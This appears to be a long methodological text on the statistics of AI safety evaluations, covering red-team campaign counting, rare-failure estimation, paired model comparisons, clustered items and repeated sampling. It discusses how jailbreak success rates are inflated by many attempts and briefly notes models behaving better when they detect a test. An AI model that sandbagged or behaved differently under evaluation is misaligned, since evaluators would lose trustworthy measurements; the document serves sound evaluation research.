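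A high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a clean campaign strong evidence of safety. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models (q₁) and 85% of acceptable ones (q₀), five clean campaigns provide less evidence than one clean campaign that better distinguishes the two groups. These probabilities are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. Estimating q₁ requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and estimating q₀ requires testing the campaign on models known to be acceptable. If the model being evaluated behaves better when it detects a test, the q₁ measured on the reference model will be too high for the evaluated model.

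The campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the experts send, because each message depends on the answers to earlier ones. If one campaign finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the campaign's success rate is 95%. Treating a hundred messages as independent trials would give a limit of about 3% by the same formula. Kaur calls counting messages as separate trials the most likely way to misuse the framework in the evaluator's favour. To get a second trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over.

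Complete successes on dangerous multi-step tasks are so rare that some evaluators divide a task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed one such published test, in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They used those 40 failures to ask how many attempts the models could make in deployment with 97.5% confidence that the probability of completing the whole task would stay at or below 1%.

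The record covers at least 169 attempts if every mistake sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed. Both figures assume that an agent's chance of success in deployment is never higher than its chance from the prepared states. The test cannot check this assumption, and an agent that learns from its failed attempts would violate it.

### Prompts in the test and requests in use

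The bound from a result of no failures, like any other result from a suite, holds only for the population that the items came from. Littlewood and Strigini likewise write that predicting how reliable ordinary software will be in operation requires test cases that statistically represent the inputs it will receive.

Kaur measured how similar the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench are to 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The comparison was made once with word frequencies and once with a neural network's representation of each sentence. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by word frequencies and 0.19 by sentence representations. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement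 between them is not evidence that they represent real use.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Most people do not ask chatbots for dangerous things, so a benchmark of harmful requests ought to look different from ordinary traffic. The relevant comparison is with requests from people trying to misuse a model, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. If benchmark prompts are more provocative than real ones, a result of no failures may even understate how safe the model is in everyday use. But that also depends on an assumption about how the two populations are related, which the result can't establish.

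A developer with access to real conversations can avoid some of the guesswork. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated judge then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of those measured after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, while the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, and less from changes in what users asked.

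The method still assumes that next month's users will resemble last month's and that the simulation works like the product. For GPT-5.4, predicting that each rate would stay the same did about as well on average as the simulation, although the simulation did better for behaviours whose rates changed by half or more. The method also needs a lot of data. Williams and colleagues set a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour, and by the rule of three, ruling out a rate that low takes about 100,000 conversations with no failures.

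### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Sampling alone becomes impractical at failure rates well above those that matter for the worst harms. Certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). For conventional programs, a proof can reduce that number. If analysis shows that a program can fail only within a region containing one input in a million, testers need to sample only that region and certify a failure rate there of one in a thousand, which takes about 3,000 clean runs.

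Such proofs are rarely possible for language models, so researchers have looked for other substitutes. Most of their methods use the variation between a model's responses to the same prompt, since a model that answers safely once can still have a small probability of answering unsafely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the prompts when it always chose the most likely next word, which yields a single response per prompt, but 74% of the prompts produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each.

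Extrapolation uses those small probabilities to predict what a larger number of prompts would reveal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability, p, that each prompt elicits a certain behaviour, and converted it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). In the extreme tail of many distributions, the share S of prompts that score above ψ follows a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale:

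log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but is a narrower measure than harm in general.

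Jones and colleagues make up for the missing data by assuming that the tail continues in the same straight line beyond the prompts tested. They also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The line is fitted to only ten points, so an unlucky sample can tilt it, and in their main test the forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

In importance sampling, researchers make a version of the model that misbehaves more often, sample from it, and correct for the difference. Each harmful response x counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure, where p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that response and q(x) is the altered model's. Suppose 50 of 500 responses from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to give each of them. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues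 estimated rates of about this size with 500 samples, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

In theory, the correction requires only that the altered model have some chance of producing every harmful response that the original can. But Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) found in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an altered model can fail mostly in a few easy ways and almost never in the others. The estimate is then far too low in most runs and occasionally far too high, and a researcher may not notice because the model still produces plenty of harmful samples. Their method adjusts the altered model's training to keep the weights stable. They tested it on events as rare as one in a billion whose probabilities they could estimate independently, but they used small models and mostly simple events, such as the appearance of particular words.

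Other methods avoid building an altered model:

- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the original model partway through its responses, copy the ones that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the rest, adjusting the weights to compensate. The estimate is correct on average whatever signal picks the promising responses. With a poor signal, though, it can vary so much that a single run is of little use.
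- Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, fit a probability distribution to a model's internal activations and search that distribution for failures. Their substitute for missing data is the fitted distribution, which has to be right in the tail, where there is least data to fit. They tested it only on transformers with one, two or four layers.

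Parulekar and Liu also found that the best estimator depends on which error is worse. One older method tended to overestimate rare probabilities, which made it the better choice when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm.

Except for the extrapolation and the last method, these methods estimate the failure rate for a fixed prompt, and a precise estimate may not hold after a small change to that prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the StrongREJECT prompts in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one prompt, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, rose from about one in a million to 19%. They could still use a sample of these rewordings to predict the worst results on unseen rewordings from the same collection, but a new kind of request would again have been outside the tested population.

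## Comparing two models on the same items

Developers often run a safety suite on a new model and on the model it will replace, to see whether the failure rate has fallen. Miller's power formula gives the number of items this takes. The version given earlier puts all the random variation into a single term, V. In full, the formula is

n = (z_s + z_p)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- δ is still the difference to detect.
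- z_s and z_p are the multipliers for significance and power, 1.96 and 0.84 in the shorter version. For 90% power, z_p rises to 1.28.
- ω² is the variance between items. Each model has some probability of failing each item, and ω² measures how much the gap between the two probabilities varies from item to item.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between repeated answers to the same item, averaged over the items. K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per item, so asking again shrinks these terms.

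To derive the formula, suppose the evaluator declares a difference whenever the observed gap exceeds a cutoff in either direction. The standard error of the gap is SE = √(V/n), where V is everything in the second bracket. If the models are equally safe, the observed gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a cutoff of 1.96 × SE keeps false positives to 5%. If the true difference is δ, the curve is centred on δ, and 80% of the observed gaps exceed the cutoff when it lies 0.84 × SE below δ. So δ must equal (1.96 + 0.84) × SE, and solving for n gives the formula. Halving δ quadruples the number of items needed, while raising the power from 80% to 90% adds about a third.

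The worked example behind the earlier figure of 969 items assumes continuous scores and no variation between repeated answers, so its V of 1/9 consists entirely of ω². Based on this example, Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 items. The example has a small error, because it derives 1/9 from two sets of uniformly distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5, which would actually give a variance of 1/12 and a requirement of 727 items. A variance of 1/9 requires a correlation of one third.

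With V = 1/9, the minimum detectable effect is about 6 points for the whole 240-item suite and 20.9 points for a single category of 20 items. With V = 1/12, the figures are 5.2 and 18.1. The figure for 20 items is only a rough guide, and for pass/fail items it is too low. Two models whose failure rates differ by 21 points must get different grades on at least 21% of the items, but a variance of 1/9 implies that they differ on only about 15%.

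### What pairing gains

If each model answers its own sample of items, the variance of the gap is the sum of the two models' variances. If both answer the same items, it is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail the same items. In that case, a suite that happens to contain many difficult prompts raises both failure rates but barely changes the gap between them.

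According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), the question scores of frontier models on popular evaluations have correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. For two models with equal variances and a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the number of items needed by 1 − ρ, so correlations in this range save 30% to 70% of the items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked this on 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The unpaired calculation asked for a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired calculation to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is already paired.)

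Some power calculators return a sample size based on the variance of only one model. Multiplying that number by 1 − ρ leaves out the other model's variance and gives about half the required sample size. For failure rates of 35% and 40% with ρ = 0.3, Kotawala found that three of five formulas and tools led to 515 items instead of the correct 1,028.

### The exact McNemar test

For pass/fail items, the exact McNemar test makes the paired comparison without a normal approximation. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) sets out the steps and uses the test to compare two models' handling of Yiddish. The test drops items that both models pass or both fail, because they give no information about which model is better. On the remaining items, called discordant, exactly one model fails. If the models are equally safe, each discordant item is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability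 that this many fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the discordant items did.

If each discordant item is equally likely to favor either model, the probability that five such items all favor the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%. A comparison with fewer than six discordant items therefore cannot reach two-sided 5% significance.

| Discordant items | Most even split that is significant | p-value |
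|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0.063 at best |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 0.039 |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 0.043 |

In a category of 20 items, the observed gap must be at least six items, or 30 points, to be significant. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap must be about 37 points by exact calculation, compared with 21 points by the formula, even if every disagreement favours the same model.

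The test result also depends on how many failures the two models share. Suppose the old model fails 24 of the 240 items and the new one fails 14. If they have 12 failures in common, the old model alone fails 12 items and the new model alone fails two, which gives a p-value of 0.013. If they have only four in common, the split is 20 to 10 and the p-value is 0.099. The published failure rates would be 10% and 5.8% in both cases.

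Anyone who has only the published rates must use an unpaired test. Chandrahas (2026) had to do this in *evalci*, a paper on a free Python package for such comparisons. The paper compares nine models on MMLU, a 14,042-question test of general knowledge. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A paired test might have found some of these gaps significant, since some MMLU questions are probably harder for every model.

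When there are many discordant items, software usually replaces the exact test with an approximation. The evalci package does so when there are 25 or more. The substitution seldom changes a conclusion, but Kotawala found a case where it would. Two open models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. It matters little which side of 0.05 such a result falls on, because if the true gap were exactly 0.46 points, a new sample of the same size would give a significant result only about half the time.

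### Why rare failures are hard to compare

Kaur audited eight evaluation suites by simulating comparisons between an old model that fails 1% of requests and a new one that fails 0.5%. For each suite size, 8,000 simulations drew the two models' failures independently and applied a one-sided test at the 5% level. The test detected the improvement 18.7% of the time with HarmBench, 22.6% with the slightly larger AdvBench, and only 59.3% with the largest suite, which has 2,100 items. Reaching 80% power requires the 3,679 prompts per model mentioned earlier, or 4,670 with a two-sided test.

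As Chandrahas recounts, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) showed that many standard test sets in language processing were too small to reliably detect the improvements that papers reported on them. Safety suites have the added difficulty that failures are rare.

Suppose a model's failure rate falls from p to p/2. The difference to detect is p/2, so δ² in the formula is p²/4. For small p, the variance is close to the sum of the two failure rates, which is 1.5p. The number of items per model is then proportional to 1.5p / (p²/4) = 6/p. If failures are ten times rarer, detecting the same relative improvement takes about ten times as many items. The table uses Kaur's one-sided standard with 80% power and separate samples.

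| Old rate | New rate | Items per model | Expected failures, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 340 | 34 and 17 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 3,680 | 37 and 18 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 37,000 | 37 and 19 |

The last column hardly changes. A suite has to be large enough for the old model to fail about 35 times, whatever its failure rate. In the 240-item suite, a model with a 1% failure rate fails 2.4 items on average, and one with a 0.5% rate fails 1.2. When Kaur raised the old model's failure rate to 8%, four of the eight suites had adequate power.

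Two of the eight suites, XSTest and SafetyBench, do not measure harmful answers. XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The assumed failure rate of 1% is still realistic for a commercial model. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on requests that clearly violate its policies, which is a failure rate of about 1.2%.

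Kaur's simulations are unpaired, so they leave out the power that developers can gain, without adding items, by comparing both models on the same items. In the best case, the new model fails only items that the old one also fails. The models then disagree on 0.5% of items, with the old model failing each time, and an exact one-sided test has 80% power with about 1,340 items. This is far fewer than an unpaired comparison needs, but still more than five times the size of the example suite. The audit's test also favors small suites because it relies on the normal approximation. It would count three failures for the old model and none for the new one as a significant improvement, but an exact test would not.

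### Showing that a new model is no less safe

Low power also weakens claims that nothing has changed. Suppose the old model fails 24 of the 240 items and the new one fails 28, with 12 items that only the old model fails and 16 that only the new one fails. The difference is far from significant (McNemar p = 0.57), but the 95% Bonett–Price interval for the change in failure rate runs from a decrease of 2.8 percentage points to an increase of 6.1. A new model that fails 16% of requests would fit these results about as well as one that is slightly safer than the old one.

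*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) states that a non-significant result is consistent both with equivalent methods and with a test that had too little power. Treating such a result as proof of safety also rewards bad design, because running fewer items makes a non-significant result more likely, and running only five guarantees one.

Safety reports often compare a new model with earlier ones. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's behaviour in multi-turn conversations as in line with Opus 4.8's. Anthropic also wrote that another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. To judge either statement, a reader needs to know how large an increase in failures would be acceptable and whether the data rule out a larger one.

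The evaluator can answer that with a non-inferiority test. The evaluator first chooses a margin, ε, the largest increase in the failure rate that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by ε or more. As *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains, the evaluator can reject this hypothesis when the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval for the difference is below ε, which is equivalent to a one-sided test at 2.5%. In the example just given, the upper limit is 6.1 points, so the new model would pass with a margin of 7 points and fail with a margin of 5.

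If the two models are in fact equally safe, the sample size for 80% power comes from Miller's formula with ε in place of δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / ε²

For equally safe models and pass/fail items with one answer each, V is simply the share of discordant items.

| Failure rate of both models | Discordant items | Margin | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5 points | about 350 |
| 10% | 11% | 3 points | 969 |
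| 10% | 11% | 2 points | about 2,180 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 point | about 785 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5 points | about 3,140 |

Showing that a new model is at most 3 points worse takes 969 items, as many as detecting a 3-point difference. The 240-item suite can support a margin of about 6 points. Both figures assume that the two models are equally safe. If the new model is one point worse, a 3-point margin leaves only 2 points to spare, and the requirement rises to about 2,180 items. If it is one point better, about 545 are enough.

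The plain normal interval for the difference is also unreliable for small categories. If both models pass all 20 privacy items, the interval has zero width, and the new model would seem to meet any margin. The Bonett–Price interval runs from −12.6 to +12.6 points, so the result supports only margins of about 13 points or more.

Choosing the margin is a judgement about harm, which the evaluator has to make before seeing the results. Medical researchers make the same choice. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia, which set its margin at 8 percentage points. The observed difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, well within the margin. An 8-point margin would be far too loose for comparisons with a model that fails 1% of requests, because a new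 model could fail almost 9% and still pass. If a developer compares each release only with the previous one and allows a 2-point margin each time, the model could get 10 points worse over five releases without failing a test. Comparing every release with the same reference model avoids this.

### When two percentages measure different things

The comparison so far assumes that both failure rates measure the same quantity and that noise is the only problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons often don't meet the first assumption. They study the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attempt to get round a model's safeguards succeeds. They say that comparing such rates requires conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, and measurement validity,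 meaning that the measurements capture those quantities accurately.

One of their examples compares two attack methods on the same Llama 2 model, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method that scored 31%, the researchers generated one final response per request. For the other, they generated 392 responses per request, picked the most promising and counted the request as a success if that response was harmful. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%. The 31% measures how often a single response was harmful, while the 89% measures how often the pick from 392 was, so the gap between them doesn't show which attack is more effective.

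Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repetition alone elicits harmful responses by sending 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B unaltered, 50 times each, at a high temperature. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on that model, and most scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that some of the apparent success of elaborate attacks came from the number of attempts.

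Running two models on the same items with the same number of attempts removes this problem. It doesn't remove errors of measurement, even with the same judge. If α is the true failure rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches and FPR is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. But it catches 76% of the first model's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, while for the second model the figures are 90% and 30%. The measured rates come out at 46% and 60%.

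More items make this worse, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. With about 200 items per model, the false 14-point difference would be significant in an ordinary unpaired test four times in five, and with 2,000 it almost always would be. The example is hypothetical, but judges do make this kind of error. The developers of one attack noticed that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

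The items can also be invalid. The 160 requests came from a study in which each was meant to break a provider's usage policy. Among the ten on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where a helpful answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A higher "failure rate" on such items may only mean that a model is more helpful.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how much evaluation choices can change a ranking. They ran eight attack methods on three open models, using 50 requests and three judging procedures. One method ranked first, with an average success rate of 96.0%, when any response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but last, with 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. In a separate test, one method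 led another by 32 points under the original settings and trailed it by 50 points after the researchers changed the number and arrangement of attempts. The exact figures are uncertain with only 50 requests, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, but an 82-point swing is far larger than sampling error would normally produce.

Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red teaming that looks for examples of harmful behaviour, since an example is useful without a comparison. For rates that people will compare, they recommend defining in advance what counts as a success, which requests to use and how many attempts to allow, and reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model.

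## How many of the items are independent

Every sample size given so far assumes that the items are independent, meaning that the result on one item doesn't help predict the result on another. Many suites don't meet this assumption. Someone who needs 240 prompts may write 48 scenarios and have a language model word each one in five ways. A model that helps with a phishing email when the user asks politely will probably also help when the user mentions a security class. If it fails on all five wordings, the evaluator learns little more than they did from the first failure.

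Items are also not independent when they share a template and differ only in a few words, when they ask one question in several languages, or when they try different attacks on one request. Near-duplicates also get in by accident, like AdvBench's 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, and comparing the text doesn't reliably catch them. For *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen pooled AdvBench with HarmBench and removed prompts that closely matched an earlier one character by character, but 491 of AdvBench's 520 prompts remained.

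### The design effect

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how strongly results agree within a group, such as several wordings of the same scenario. At ρ = 0 the wordings fail independently, and at ρ = 1 they all pass or all fail. If the overall failure rate is p and one wording has failed, another wording of the same scenario fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which is 55% when p = 10% and ρ = 0.5.

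The effect on the standard error follows from adding up variances. The sum of m results in a group has m variances of size σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the group's average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent results would give σ²/m, so the bracket shows how much the correlation inflates the variance. Statisticians call it the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would carry as much information:

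n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 48 scenarios with five wordings each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 240 prompts give as much information as 80 independent prompts. The standard error of a 10% failure rate rises from 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points. Each hazard category has four scenarios, and its 20 prompts are equivalent to fewer than seven independent ones.

Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. With ρ = 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25. In groups of 25, the effective sample size (n_eff) is therefore only 29% of the nominal sample. Adding more wordings of each scenario helps less and less, because n_eff can never exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ. In the example, that ceiling is 96, however many wordings each scenario has.

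Grouped items are common in current suites. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company tests political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, or nine pairs per topic. If ρ, the correlation between results on the same topic, were 0.1, the 1,350 pairs would give as much precision as 750 independent pairs. If ρ were 0.5, they would give only as much as 270.

### Clustered standard errors

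Evaluators seldom know ρ before a test, but afterwards they can estimate the error directly from the results. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. In its simplest form it is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) ]² )

where s_ic is the result on item i in group c (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) and s̄ is the overall failure rate. The inner sum adds up the deviations within one group. When the results in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the deviations accumulate instead of cancelling, and the error grows.

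Suppose the model fails 24 of the 240 prompts, and all the failures come from five scenarios. Four of these fail in every wording, and the fifth fails in four of its five wordings. The clustered standard error is 4.2 points, more than twice the ordinary 1.9. The published failure rate would still be 10%, but its 95% interval widens from 6.2%–13.8% to 1.7%–18.3%.

Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on three capability tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

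| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but carries much less information, partly because its groups are larger and partly because questions within a group are more correlated. The ratios imply a correlation of about 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H. Since ρ can differ this much between two tests of the same general kind, a value borrowed from another suite needs checking. In MGSM, ten translations of a problem gave slightly less information than three separate problems. Translated safety prompts could give more or less than that.

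The evaluator has to group the items in a way that suits the claim. Suppose a suite combines 24 harmful requests with 10 attack templates, and one template works on every request while the other nine never work. The failure rate is 10%. If the items are grouped by request, each group has one failure in ten, so the clustered standard error is zero. If they are grouped by template, it is 9.5 percentage points. For a claim about attacks in general, the second figure is a much better estimate of the uncertainty, since a different set of ten templates might have included none that work, or three. Grouping by request is appropriate only if the claim is limited to these ten templates.

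Comparisons between models need the same correction, and Miller applies the formula to the differences between the two models' scores. If those differences also have a design effect of 3, the 240-item suite's minimum detectable effect rises from about 6 points to more than 10. The exact McNemar test does not make this correction. Six discordant items that all favour the new model give a p-value of 0.031, but if they are wordings of only two scenarios, they are closer to two independent items than six, and two independent discordant items would favour the same model half the time by chance.

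### Too few groups

A clustered standard error is itself an estimate, based on one number per group. A category built from four scenarios provides only four numbers, which is too few to measure variation reliably. If the model passes every item, the clustered and ordinary standard errors are both zero.

Bowyer and colleagues also ran their simulations with questions in groups of varying difficulty. With little data, neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval reached its stated coverage. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which work well for independent items, also fell short of their stated coverage because they don't account for the groups.

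In a simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian interval based on a beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size. This model gives each group its own pass rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate. The spread of that distribution determines how correlated the items within a group are. The method draws many combinations of overall rate and spread from a prior, weights each by how well it fits the observed results, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted overall rates as the interval. The simulation favoured this method because its data came from the same model and priors. Still, the method is a practical choice for a suite with few scenarios, and Bowyer and colleagues provide code for it.

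The beta-binomial model also gives an upper limit when there are no failures. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. In the example, putting 80 into that formula would give a one-sided 95% upper limit of 3.7%, while the beta-binomial model gives 2.7%. The figures below come from the beta-binomial model.

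| Correlation between wordings | No failures in 240 prompts (48 scenarios) | No failures in 20 prompts (4 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 13.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 29% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 53% |

Clustering also makes a model more likely to pass by luck. With ρ = 0.5 and five wordings per scenario, a model with a 1% failure rate has about a 33% chance of passing all 240 prompts, compared with 9% if the prompts were independent.

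If a model has no failures, the evaluator can't estimate ρ from its results and has to assume a value or take one from similar models that did fail. Counting scenarios instead of prompts, as in the bottom row, is the cautious choice.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

Asking a model the same prompt several times creates groups of another kind, in which the prompt is the group and the answers are its members. Extra answers reduce only the part of a score's variance that comes from the responses. With K answers to each of n items, Miller's formula for the whole variance is

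[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

Here x is an item's probability of failure, which varies between items, and E(σ²) is the average variance between answers to the same item.

In Miller's example, the items' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Var(x) = 1/12 and E(σ²) = 1/6. Two answers per item cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half and six by five ninths. Unlimited answers would cut it by two thirds, whereas six times as many items would cut it by five sixths. (How to divide a budget between items and repeats is a question for the planning stage.)

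These figures correspond to a correlation of ρ = 1/3 between answers to the same item. In general, repeating items can reduce the variance by at most a fraction 1 − ρ. If the same few prompts fail every time, ρ is close to 1 and repeats reduce the variance by almost nothing.

Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent. Five answers to each of 240 prompts make 1,200 answers, but if answers to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ = 1/3, they carry about as much information as 514 independent answers. The simplest remedy is to average the answers to each prompt, then calculate the standard error from the 240 averages.

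Lowering the temperature also makes answers more repeatable, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise. In the same example, a model that always chose its likeliest answer would either always pass or always fail a given item. The variance of a single run would stay the same, but repeating the run would no longer reduce it. The average score can also change. If the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at temperature zero. Evaluators should therefore test a model at the temperature its users will get.

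### What repeated safety tests found

Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds, for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label, although some of the differences came from the judge.

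For Llama 3.1 8B, taking three answers instead of one raised agreement with the majority of all 20 answers from 92.5% to 95.1%, and taking ten raised it to 97.8%. These figures combine all four temperatures. When Larsen held the temperature fixed and compared one answer with the majority of five, agreement fell from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1. All these figures slightly overstate agreement, because each majority includes the answers being compared with it.

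The unstable prompts were concentrated in a few areas. On Llama, 89% of the 112 copyright requests had fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20, but none of the 15 self-harm requests did.

Larsen's conclusion that a single answer per prompt is not enough for a reliable safety assessment holds for classifying individual prompts, but not for estimating the failure rate across many prompts. Suppose a model fails every prompt 10% of the time. The majority label over repeated answers would be "safe" for virtually every prompt, so a score based on those labels would show almost no failures. One answer to each of many prompts would give a failure rate of about 10%, which is the rate users would experience.

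*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models, from the small Gemma 3N to GPT-4o, on prompts based on AIR-BENCH 2024. Each model answered each prompt three times at temperature 0. In 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, none of the three answers failed. The average failure rate was 14.4%.

If every pair had failed at that average rate, only 63% would have produced three clean answers. The observed share was higher because the failures were concentrated in some of the pairs. Under a beta-binomial model, the average rate and the observed share imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 between answers to the same prompt, so three answers provided little more information than one.

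Broadwater then collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at temperature 0.8. A second account of the study, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), reports that every model had fewer prompts with no failures after 100 answers than after three. Broadwater found that estimates stabilized after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt.

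Sampling one answer per prompt gives the right average failure rate in expectation, though with more noise than sampling several. The first account's claim that testing with few answers systematically underestimates the risk of failure is therefore wrong for the average over all prompts. It has some merit for individual prompts, since a prompt with a 5% failure rate can easily produce three clean answers. The share of prompts with at least one failure can only grow as answers accumulate, even though the model is no less safe.

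The number of prompts also limits what the study can show about whole risk categories. The first account gives about 225 prompts and the second about 90, but both describe five per category. Collecting a hundred answers to each of five prompts gives 500 answers, but still samples only five prompts from the category. Broadwater handles this correctly in one part of the second account by resampling whole prompts, rather than single answers, to compute confidence intervals.

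The designs suit different questions, and each has its own unit to count.

| Design | Question it answers | Unit to count |
|---|---|---|
| Many prompts, one answer each | How often does the model fail on requests of this kind? | Prompt |
| A few prompts, many answers each | How often does the model fail on these particular prompts? | Answer, separately for each prompt |
| Several answers, majority label | Does the model usually refuse this prompt? | Prompt |
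| Several answers, any failure counts | Can a persistent user get an unsafe answer? | Prompt, with the number of attempts stated |
| Several wordings of each scenario | Does the result depend on the wording? | Scenario |

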